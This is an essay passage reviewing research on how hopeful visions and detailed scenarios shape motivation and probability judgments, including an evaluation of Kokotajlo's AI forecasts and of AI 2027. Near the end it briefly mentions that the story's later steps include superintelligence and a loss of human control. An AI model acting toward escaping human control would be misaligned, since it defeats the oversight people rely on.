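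The scenario's influence on how people discuss policy is easier to trace. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law in Texas and hosted the Lawfare interview, said he would assign the scenario to his students and have them test their own ideas in the same way. Alexander wants voters to use it as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good. Kokotajlo hopes others will publish rival scenarios so that people can argue about which is more realistic. He also hopes officials will eventually play out their AI plans as seriously as armies play out theirs.

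The authors have also changed their minds about the order of events. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now wishes they had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He calls this more plausible and a better strategy, since Chinese officials would have more reason to take the offer seriously, and the benefits would start sooner if AI advances faster than expected. He credits feedback from various people, and Ngo had made a similar case for starting at home in his critique. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that Ngo may be right that talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story, although the team used that language to appeal to Washington's existing views.

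In August the project published tentative proposals for domestic rules, including a temporary pause on more capable systems and a minimum share of computing power for serving customers. On September 30 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee and made two recommendations that were much narrower than Plan A. He asked for far more transparency from the AI industry, and for companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to roughly 10 percent.

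## Do hopeful visions make people act?

It is hard to tell whether Plan A prompted the AI employees' open letter, because it is seldom possible to separate a vision's effect from everything else happening at the time. Psychologists can test for such effects more directly by asking some people to imagine a hopeful future and others to imagine something else, then comparing what they do next. Some of these experiments suggest that pleasant images of the future make people try less hard, while others suggest that imagining an ideal society makes people more willing to change their own. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured very different amounts of effort.

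### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expectations from fantasies. An expectation is a judgment of how likely a wanted event is, based largely on past performance. A fantasy is an image of that event, which people can enjoy whatever the odds. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) measured both in four groups of people who wanted something difficult, and later checked how they did.

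Researchers in Munich asked 83 male students near the end of their degrees how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Two years later, 40 of them reported how their job search had gone. The other three groups finished short stories about their own futures and rated how pleasant their thoughts had been. For example, a student with a crush on a classmate read that the classmate comes to class early and looks for a seat, then wrote what happened next.

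| Group | Result | Link with expecting success | Link with pleasant fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 German students looking for work | Job offers over two years | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| 77 American students with a crush | Relationship about five months later | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| 117 American students in a psychology course | Improvement in grade over six weeks | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| 51 German patients having a hip replaced | Movement of the hip two weeks after surgery | 0.27 | −0.43 |

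The figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. People who expected success also tended to have more pleasant fantasies, so the figure for expectations is adjusted for fantasies, and the figure for fantasies is adjusted for expectations. In all four groups, people who expected success did better, and people with the most pleasant fantasies did worse than their expectations alone would suggest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, which is about 15 percent for fantasies and job offers but less than 3 percent for fantasies and grades. Without the adjustment for expectations, the correlations of fantasies with romance and grades both shrink to −0.10, which is too weak to tell from chance in groups of this size.

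The daydreamers also seem to have made less effort. Students with the rosiest thoughts about working life sent out fewer job applications. In the psychology course, the daydreamers studied less, which statistically explained why their grades improved less.

However, Oettingen and Mayer didn't assign anyone to daydream, so trouble may have led to the daydreams. A student with poor prospects, for example, might console himself with pictures of success. The researchers tested a version of this idea on the hip patients by controlling for sex, weight and the condition of the hip before surgery, and the link remained. They couldn't control for everything, though, and they lost touch with more than half of the Munich students.

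Two raters who didn't know the hypothesis also scored how far each patient's stories idealized the recovery, for instance by leaving out pain and setbacks. Patients who enjoyed their fantasies more had written more idealized stories, but it was their enjoyment that predicted recovery, not the idealization itself. If readers respond the same way, adding a few obstacles to a vision won't help much as long as they still sit back and enjoy it.

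### Why a pleasant picture can sap energy

Oettingen's explanation is that people who imagine a success get some of the satisfaction early and lose sight of the work still ahead. If so, a pleasant fantasy should leave them less energetic. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, tested this in four experiments with American students, this time randomly assigning what each student fantasized about. They measured energy either by asking how excited, enthusiastic and active people felt or by taking their systolic blood pressure, which rises when a person prepares for a demanding task.

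In one experiment, 164 women spent three minutes imagining themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the others asked themselves whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Blood pressure fell by an average of 1.7 millimeters of mercury among the women who imagined being admired and rose by 0.2 among those who questioned the shoes. The difference was small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation between the women. In another experiment, 50 students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning rated their energy at 2.2 on a five-point scale, against 2.8 for those who imagined that things would go badly.

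Fantasies lowered blood pressure more when they were about a pressing need. Eighty students who hadn't eaten or drunk for at least four hours ate salty crackers, and half of them could then drink as much water as they liked. Each student imagined either getting an A on an exam or drinking a big glass of ice water. Among those who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.1 after the imagined A and by 1.6 after the imagined water. Among those who were still thirsty, it fell by 4.5 after the imagined water and not at all after the imagined A. If this carries over to politics, an appealing picture of a fairer society may relax the readers who most want one.

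Only one of the four experiments followed people out of the laboratory. Forty-nine students wrote about the coming week, and 23 of them were asked to imagine everything going well. Those 23 felt less energetic right away than the other 26, and a week later they reported coping less well with everyday demands. Their lower energy at the start statistically explained the difference in coping. But the students judged their own weeks, and 6 of the 23 never came back, compared with 3 of the 26.

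Kappes and Oettingen stress that an idealized future can be realistic. Getting an A is plausible for many students, and imagining it still calmed them down. A plausible story can therefore have the same effect on readers if its future is pleasant enough to enjoy in advance.

The effect seems to depend on how hard the task is. Kappes and Oettingen cite an experiment by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) in which imagining an easy act, such as accepting a free trial of cable television, made people more likely to do it. In a review, Oettingen and Reininger (2016) likewise say the harm is limited to wishes that are hard to fulfill. A hopeful vision of the car-free city might therefore persuade a resident to sign a petition but leave them less ready for a year of campaigning.

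### Putting the obstacle next to the wish

Oettingen recommends a remedy she calls mental contrasting. A person imagines the wish coming true, then thinks about what stands in the way today. In the experiments of Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), people who did this became strongly committed to the goal if they expected to succeed and weakly committed if they didn't. People who only fantasized, or only thought about the present, were moderately committed whatever their chances. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) found signs that contrasting also gives people energy when they expect success, including in an experiment where participants faced giving a talk on camera.

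On this theory, a resident who only dreams about quiet streets and another who only complains about traffic would both support the car-free campaign mildly, whether its chance of success was 5 percent or 50 percent. A third resident who imagined the quiet streets and then thought about the six council elections would have to decide whether the campaign could win, and would either join it fully or drop it. Advocates of ambition can accept this reason to care about plausibility, because it is the readers who face the obstacles who act on the odds.

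But the odds they act on may be the wrong ones. Oettingen and her colleagues ask people how likely success is, whereas the residents' group had reason to choose the car-free city because of how much its work would raise the chance of success. Someone who thought about the obstacles and noticed only that the campaign would probably fail might give up. For a personal goal such as passing an exam, the likelihood of success and the difference a person can make tend to go together, because a student's own effort decides much of the result. For a political goal they can be far apart, so a writer who wants readers to persist has to show them both.

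Two older findings suggest how a writer might do this. Oettingen and Mayer recount a study by Shelley Taylor and her colleagues in which students who imagined the tedious steps toward an A worked harder and did better than students who imagined getting it. This favors describing how people reach a better society as well as the society itself. Sherman, Skov and colleagues (1981) had people imagine doing well or badly on word puzzles. Those who imagined failing did better, but when people had to predict their performance before starting, those who imagined succeeding did better. Asking readers to estimate the odds of a hopeful story coming true may therefore make it less likely to leave them complacent, though results from a few minutes of word puzzles may not apply to efforts to change a city.

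### Imagining an ideal society

All these experiments concern private wishes. *Functions of Utopia* (2018), a paper by the psychologists Fernando, Burden and colleagues, extends the question to whole societies. It starts from the sociologist Levitas's idea that imagining a utopia can make people want change, make them more critical of their own society, or give them an escape from it.

In one experiment, 201 Americans recruited online answered a questionnaire, some of them after first writing about their own ideal society. It asked how much they wanted to do things like give money to an organization working for change, volunteer for it, or talk to friends and family about the need for change. People who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, and the others averaged 4.34. The difference is 0.34 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen utopian writer would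 score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60 percent of the time. The utopian writers were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to call it fair, but no more drawn to escapist daydreams.

In a second experiment, with 197 people, some described only their ideal society, some described it and then their present society (mental contrasting), and some described the two in reverse order. The control groups wrote about an ordinary day or about present society alone. Mental contrasting made people more willing to act, as Oettingen would predict, but describing the ideal society alone worked equally well. People who began with the present and ended with the ideal were no more willing to act than the control groups. If that holds up, an essay that spends twenty pages on today's problems and ends with a hopeful picture of the future has its parts in the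 wrong order. But each group had only about 40 people, so the result may not hold up.

This seems to contradict the finding that pleasant fantasies sap energy. The researchers suggest that people can hardly think of an ideal society without noticing how their own falls short, so anyone who describes a utopia is already contrasting the two. This guess is reasonable, since More wrote *Utopia* partly to criticize the England of his day. A simpler possible explanation is that fantasies can help with easy acts, and circling a number on a questionnaire takes no more effort than accepting a free trial of cable television. Students who imagined a wonderful week might also have said, if asked, that they planned to work hard.

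The researchers also pooled these results with surveys in which people who often think about utopias reported more interest in changing society. The pooled effect on willingness to act is 0.66 standard deviations, almost twice the 0.34 in the first experiment. The pooled figure also reflects any other differences between people who often think about utopias and people who don't, so the experiment's figure is a better guide to what a writer might achieve.

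### Which imagined societies move people

People in those experiments invented their own utopias, but readers of a vision are given somebody else's. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people one of two ready-made utopias. The Green one had clean energy, plentiful wildlife and just enough for everyone. The Sci-Fi one had robots that met almost every need, and material wealth for all. A control group described an ordinary day.

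In the first experiment, with 124 Americans, the three groups did not differ on average in how much they wanted to change society. Within the Green group, however, the more people liked the utopia, the more they wanted change and the more likely they were to give some of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the Sci-Fi utopia predicted neither. Donating is a real act, so it is better evidence than a rating, but the researchers could assign only which utopia people read about, not how much they liked it. Someone who already cares about the environment is likely to enjoy the Green city, and to give to the Sierra Club whatever they read.

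The second experiment, with 288 people, avoids that problem, because the Green group as a whole was more willing than either of the other groups to do things such as sign environmental petitions. Its weakness is that environmental petitions are a more natural response to a Green utopia than to a city full of robots. The researchers also asked about improving the economy, which suits the Sci-Fi vision better, and found no difference between the groups.

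The most useful result is that readers of the Green utopia agreed more strongly that ordinary people could help bring it about, and this belief partly accounted for their greater commitment to the environment. Fernando and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary people can't do much to invent advanced technology, and many expect it to arrive anyway. Most people expect the environment to get worse, however, so a Green society seems achievable only if people work for it.

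Belief in ordinary people's influence is the closest these experiments come to measuring the change in probability that the case for ambition depends on. It also bears on hopeful writing about AI, much of which resembles the Sci-Fi utopia and, like Amodei's essay, presents most of the benefits as coming anyway. But the two utopias differed in many other ways, including how warm people thought life there would be, so the experiment can't show that this belief was the cause.

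*Collective futures*, by Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, reports eight studies in which 595 people imagined the society of 2050 after a particular change, such as the legalization of marijuana, looser abortion laws or success in limiting climate change. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, and in people's character and values. According to Fernando and colleagues' summary, people consistently supported a change more when they thought it would make society more benevolent, meaning warmer and more moral. Writers who describe only cures and gadgets may therefore leave out what readers care about most, which is how people would treat one another.

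### Hope, fear and a workshop in Berlin

The most obvious way a good vision could move people to act is by giving them hope, but hope can also make them content with things as they are. For *Envisioning Change* (2022), Badaan, Akil and colleagues recruited Americans online at the end of March 2020, early in the pandemic. Of the 785 people in the analysis, 367 read a 300-word description of a green, high-tech and democratic society, and the other 418 read a description of Spokane Valley, a city in Washington State.

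The utopia raised people's hope for themselves by 0.16 standard deviations and their hope for society by 0.24. More hopeful people were more willing to sign petitions, protest or volunteer. But they were also more likely to think that present society is fair, and people who thought so were less willing to act. Multiplying the effects along each path in the researchers' statistical model and adding the results gives a net rise in willingness of about 0.18 points on a nine-point scale, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This estimate assumes that hope causes willingness, which the experiment didn't test, because the researchers assigned only the articles and measured hope.

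Badaan and colleagues think their questionnaire may be partly to blame. One of its statements about hope was that society is heading to a better future, which someone who already approves of society would agree with. Outside the questionnaire too, people can hope because things could change or because things already seem to be going well, and only the first kind of hope gives them a reason to protest. *When Does Hope Drive Social Change?*, a research synthesis, finds that hopeful people are usually more supportive of social change. The link is stronger when their hope stays within what is possible, which gives some support to the view that a vision has to be credible as well as attractive.

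Others put more trust in fear. In 2019 the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg told leaders at Davos that she wanted them to panic. *Expanding the Horizon of Possibility* proposes a role for both emotions, in which frightening futures loosen people's attachment to the present system and hopeful ones give them something to build in its place. The AI Futures Project also put the frightening future first, publishing *AI 2027* before Plan A, though not necessarily for this reason. Testing the theory requires showing hopeful and frightening futures to comparable groups of people. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues designed two such experiments, with 413 and 440 participants, that treat hope and fear as separate routes to collective action on climate change.

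*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026), a case report from SCRIPTS, a research cluster in Berlin, describes a workshop where groups of five wrote scenarios about AI over the next ten years, one dystopian, one utopian and one ambivalent. Isabella Hermann, an expert on science fiction, guided the utopian group despite being skeptical of utopias. She thought they could slide into authoritarianism. At earlier workshops, she had also seen people offer either flying cars and household robots, much like the students in Budapest, or a world where well-informed people automatically make the right decisions.

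Her group began by listing uses of AI that they wanted, such as fairer health care and assistants that help citizens deal with government offices. They also wanted regulation to ban business models whose algorithms divide society. Then they imagined an ordinary day in the life of a teenager named Kai. AI stayed mostly in the background of Kai's life, which revolved around learning, friends and taking part in the community. The group had one hour for this, and everyone was enthusiastic about the result. One participant said he had never thought so positively about the future, and that people can make real anything they can imagine.

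Hermann was also persuaded, and hopes that change begins this way. Her account makes it plausible that an hour's guidance can help people get past the clichés. But she describes only how a handful of people felt at the end of an afternoon, with no comparison group or later check on what they did. The participant also reached his conclusion in the way Oettingen warns against, moving straight from picturing the future to believing in it without asking what stands in the way.

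### An experiment that would separate ambition from credibility

Researchers who measured people's actual effort over months or years studied jobs, romance, grades and recovery from hip surgery. Those who studied political change mostly asked people what they intended to do, a few minutes after a writing or reading task. Neither group varied how ambitious a vision was while keeping it equally credible, or the reverse. The Green and Sci-Fi utopias come closest to such a test, but they differ in ambition, credibility and several other ways.

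A better experiment could use four versions of a story about the reader's own city in 2050:

| | Route from today | No route |
|---|---|---|
| **Large improvement** | A car-free city, with the permits, trams and elections that lead to it | The same city, with more detail about daily life there |
| **Small improvement** | Shorter commutes, with the steps that lead to them | The same commutes, with more detail about the journey |

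The extra detail keeps the stories the same length, so that readers of the versions without a route don't have less to read. A separate set of readers would first rate how much better each city is than today's and how believable its story is. This would check whether the route changes only believability and the size of the improvement changes only how much better the city seems. It might not be possible to separate the two completely, since some people will find a car-free city unbelievable however carefully the writer explains it. Measuring the remaining difference in believability would be useful, because defenders of visions that are both ambitious and credible have mostly had to assume its size.

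The researchers would then ask readers how likely the city is to come about and, separately, how much difference people like them could make. Earlier studies have tended to combine these questions. Six months later, the researchers would use attendance records instead of people's memories to count how many readers had come to a council meeting or spent an evening on a campaign. All readers could choose from the same campaigns, including one for shorter commutes and one for a car-free city, so that those who read the modest story could act on it as easily as the others.

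Such an experiment would need many more people than the largest one described here, which had 785. Suppose that 10 percent of readers turn up after three of the stories and 15 percent after the one that is both ambitious and credible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the combination has an effect neither quality has alone, researchers would need about 1,250 readers for each story, or 5,000 altogether.

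The four positions on how to write about the future predict different results. If a vision must be both ambitious and credible to make people act, only the car-free story with a route should bring more people to the meeting. If only ambition matters, both car-free stories should, and if only credibility matters, both stories with a route should. Popper's followers would want a fifth story, set tonight instead of in 2050, about a nurse who finishes her shift after the last bus has gone. They would expect it to bring in at least as many people as any of the others.

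## Does a detailed story make a future seem likelier than it is?

In that experiment, readers who learn how the city could give up its cars would probably find the car-free future more believable than readers who only learn what it would be like. They may be right to, because the explanation can show them that something they had dismissed could happen. But every permit, tram line and election the writer adds is one more thing that has to happen, so the exact story becomes less likely even as it becomes easier to believe.

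### The conjunction fallacy

Two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone. The chance that it rains and the bus is late can't exceed the chance that the bus is late, because the bus is late every time both happen. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked students to rank statements about her by probability. The great majority thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

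Other students made the same mistake even with money at stake. They could win $25 if the series they bet on came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front of that series, so it couldn't come up unless the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on the longer series, presumably because it looks more typical of a mostly green die.

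Professional forecasters make the same kind of mistake about world events. In July 1982, when Poland was under martial law, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers) were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters thus rated a break in relations together with an invasion more than three times as likely as a break for any reason.

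The two groups can't both be right, but the result doesn't show which one was further off. Perhaps the first group forgot about Poland and underestimated the chance of a break. The other questions in the study fit this reading. Students put the chance of a flood drowning more than a thousand North Americans in 1983 at 2.2 percent, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. The effect was smaller for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, where the added cause was a jump in the oil price, which most people would think of anyway. So a story can show readers a route they had overlooked, which is a good reason to raise their estimate of the outcome. But that estimate must still be at least as high as their estimate of the outcome happening by that route.

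Details raise belief most when they explain something. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man drawn at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29 percent made this mistake when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. Students read about a businessman, previously convicted of smuggling, whom the police were investigating, and ranked what the police might conclude by how likely it was. Only 23 percent ranked "killed one of his employees" above "is a drug addict". When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did, even though this ruled out other motives, such as revenge or self-defense.

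This is awkward for writers who put plausibility first, because one of their main tests is whether a writer can explain why someone would take each step. The explanation helps show that a step could happen, but it also tends to make readers overestimate the odds that it will.

### Ten likely steps

Readers usually judge a story one step at a time, but a story can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 11 percent.

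| Chance of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A ten-step story has an even chance of coming true only if each step has about a 93 percent chance of happening. Few claims about what a city council will do twenty years from now deserve that much confidence.

This arithmetic gives the chance of one exact path, but several paths can lead to the same outcome. The car-free campaign could lose the fourth election and still get a car-free city, for example because cheap shared taxis made owning a car pointless. If two more routes each have the same 11 percent chance, and only one of the three can happen, the chance of a car-free city is about 32 percent. Someone who multiplies the chances of the steps in one story and concludes that its ending is unlikely makes the opposite mistake to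 the forecasters in Istanbul.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge odds by telling stories, they favor outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, it will fail about 65 percent of the time, even though no single story of failure seems likely. Hopeful visions are more prone to this error than warnings, because a good society usually needs many things to go right, while a disaster may need only one to go wrong.

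### What scenario exercises do to judgment

People tend to be overconfident, and companies hire scenario consultants partly to correct this in their managers. Imagining several futures is supposed to make managers less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock tested such an exercise on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan describes the test on Econlib (2006).

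Tetlock first asked experts for simple estimates of whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec's separatists were strong. Their estimates added up to about 100 percent, as they should. He then had them consider the possible futures split into much more detailed branches. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, these branches combined separatist successes in elections, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. When the experts rated each branch, their estimates added up to an average of 158 percent. A similar exercise on the Japanese economy also led experts to raise their estimates for events that never happened.

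Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories "foxes". Foxes normally predict better, but they did worse in the Canadian exercise. Their estimates added up to 209 percent, and Caplan reports that the foxes who specialized in the subject made the largest errors. Hedgehogs made smaller errors because they dismissed the stranger scenarios.

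The usual repair is to scale the probabilities back until they add up to 100 percent, but this doesn't remove the distortion. In an invented example, an expert first gives a breakup a 20 percent chance and survival 80 percent. After imagining many detailed breakups, the expert raises these to 60 and 98 percent. Dividing both by 1.58 brings the total back to 100, but the breakup now has a 38 percent chance, almost twice the original estimate. Collins reports that after this kind of adjustment the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

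Experts treat the past similarly. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked professional observers of world politics how easily history could have gone differently. Experts with strong theories tended to reject the idea that an outcome they could explain had almost not happened. Imagining particular alternatives could surprise many experts, but those who put more effort into it risked assigning too much probability to too many alternatives.

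Paul Schoemaker, an American decision researcher, reached a more favorable result in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), which tested how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their estimates. People usually make these ranges too narrow. MBA students chose a strategic issue and gave ranges for figures such as a profit margin or market share. They widened these ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. If so, the effect that misled Tetlock's foxes helps people who had not considered remote possibilities.

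Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they thought about the question twice. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point this out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They also note that a later experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, which had a control group, found the opposite. Psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts of things such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

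Phadnis and colleagues then ran their own tests at American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next thirty years. The participants planned or used transport for a living. Each studied one scenario in a group, gave points to the investments that would be useful in it, and later heard how the other groups had voted in their scenarios. Before and after, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

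After scenario exercises at a state transport department and an ocean port, experts changed 55 percent and 70 percent of their judgments respectively, but their overall confidence stayed almost the same. At the port, it averaged 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 afterwards. After working in a single scenario, experts became more favorable to investments that did well in it and less favorable to those that did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they preferred more flexible ways of making an investment. These tests had no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice.

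| Study | Who took part | What they judged | After using scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Ranges for figures such as market share | Wider ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | Social trends decades ahead | More confidence |
| Tetlock | Political experts | The chance of each possible future for Canada | Estimates adding up to 158 percent |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Whether to make particular investments | No overall change in confidence, but advice that suited the scenario |

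The type of question seems to explain much of the difference. Widening a range from 10–20 percent to 5–25 percent means admitting to knowing less, but someone who rates a dozen vivid futures one at a time may not notice that any probability given to one must come from the others. The example of the transport experts also shows that people who read only one story may come to favor whatever policy suits it.

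### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Most detailed visions are set too far ahead to check yet, but people can already check Kokotajlo's earlier scenarios about AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which tells a story for each year from 2022 to 2026. He guessed what would most plausibly happen in the first year, then what would most plausibly follow in the second, and so on.

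*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 of his predictions:

| Year in the story | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

He was entirely right about 19 of the 35, which is impressive for an essay written before most people had talked to a chatbot. The share he got entirely right falls from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, much as one would expect of guesses that build on one another. The scores are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

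Kokotajlo went through the rest of the story with the editor Clara Collier. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) credits him with foreseeing that training a model would cost over $100 million and that revenue would be high enough to cover it in 2023. He also expected developers to get better answers by letting models run for longer, and AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He predicted an American fight with China over chips, but put it in 2024, two years late. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

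A forecast can be right about an outcome even if it is wrong about how it will happen, as one of Kokotajlo's successes shows. He correctly expected useful AI agents by 2025, but thought companies would get them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

Kokotajlo's worst miss was predicting that liberals and conservatives would use entirely different technology by 2026. In his story, technology companies use AI to censor and persuade, and people who resent this build separate platforms. Each step follows from the politics of 2021, but Kokotajlo now thinks the companies stopped trying to steer political debate as doing so became unfashionable, and that some changed sides. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and much of the left stayed on it.

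Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date on Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That is fair, but people reread the essay because its predictions had held up, and few would have checked a story that had gone wrong by 2023. We therefore can't infer much from this one success about how often detailed stories turn out right.

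### *AI 2027*

The sequel, *AI 2027*, is a better test because many people read it before anyone knew whether its predictions would come true. It appeared in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over all the coding at the leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced it, they called themselves "highly uncertain" and said they hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

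AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
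| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent instead of 65, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The team also admitted that a graph it had shared contained an error. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph.

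By August the authors had raised their estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts real events at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. At 75 percent of that speed, AI would take over all coding at the leading company in mid-2027. The chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was accurate. The next, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI companies' projects. The authors' largest error was predicting that the public would come to care more about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

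Outsiders reach a similar overall verdict. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions, and in April it counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were still emerging, and nine weren't yet testable. Some dangers came earlier than the story predicted. For example, the story has AI finding thousands of unknown security flaws by itself in early 2027, but Anthropic has already reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model did this.

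Readers have also criticized the grading. One objected that the authors put the leading company's advantage at zero to two months without naming the company, and that they had predicted models would be "frequently updated" without saying how often. Measuring everything as a speed is also a problem because it assumes that events are following the story, only more slowly. If China's government never merges the projects, that prediction will be wrong rather than late.

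These errors don't seem to come from telling a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that asked people only for numbers. They also overestimated the SWE-bench score for the end of 2025, guessing 88 percent when the actual score was 81, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The story's revenue forecast was closer.

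But the steps whose predicted dates have passed are the early and relatively easy ones. The steps that made *AI 2027* famous, from fully automated coding to superintelligence and the loss of human control, are all still in the future. A good record so far makes the premise of fast progress more credible, but it gives much weaker support to predictions that depend on how governments or superhuman AI would behave.

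### Keeping the odds apart from the story

Not everyone who wrote *AI 2027* expected events to follow its dates. Lifland thought there was an even chance that AI able to replace human coders would arrive by 2030, about three years later than in the story. The model behind the scenario gave December 2028. By early 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Readers who know only the story would get these forecasts wrong, and stating the odds separately corrects that misunderstanding.

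Experiments also support separate estimates. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher number, even though it is part of the first. Asking first what percentage were over 55 cut the error rate to 31 percent. Asking about 100 men instead of percentages cut it to 25 percent, and doing both cut it to 11 percent. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that such biases largely disappear when people think in counts. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. But counting is harder for a future that will happen only once, and the methods Tversky and Kahneman tried on the Linda question helped much less.

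Training can help people forecast real events. In Tetlock's later tournaments, some volunteers had less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. The scenario lessons covered the forces behind events, best and worst cases, and the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. This suggests that imagining many futures does less harm when people know they must divide a fixed amount of probability among them.

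The evidence for offering several scenarios is more mixed. Seeing several led the transport experts to choose more flexible investments, which is useful when nobody knows what will happen. But *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who saw both a best case and a worst case for a product or a stock index made more extreme forecasts for each than people who saw only one. Several stories can exaggerate the differences between futures, and readers still don't learn how likely each one is.

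None of these experiments tested whether marking assumptions helps readers, so the case for it comes from practice. People could grade Kokotajlo's stories because he committed to dates and amounts, and readers complained about the grading only where he hadn't. Marking which steps in Plan A were guesses, which were recommendations and which were necessary would also have spared its readers some confusion.

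Detailed stories can mislead their authors too. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a scenario sometimes makes him take a possibility more seriously, because he finds that "each of these steps makes perfect sense". At other times he finds a hole in the plot that he can't fix. Finding a hole is more reliable evidence, because one impossible step rules out a story, while a story with ten sensible steps may still have only an 11 percent chance of happening. Authors can guard against overestimating a story's odds by writing them down before and after writing it, then explaining any increase by something they learned from the writing, such as a route they had overlooked.

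The car-free story could include two probability estimates beside its title, one for the route through the six elections and one for a car-free city by any route. If the first is 5 percent, the second must be at least 5 percent. A reader who finds the trams and parking permits convincing can then see how likely the author thinks that route is.

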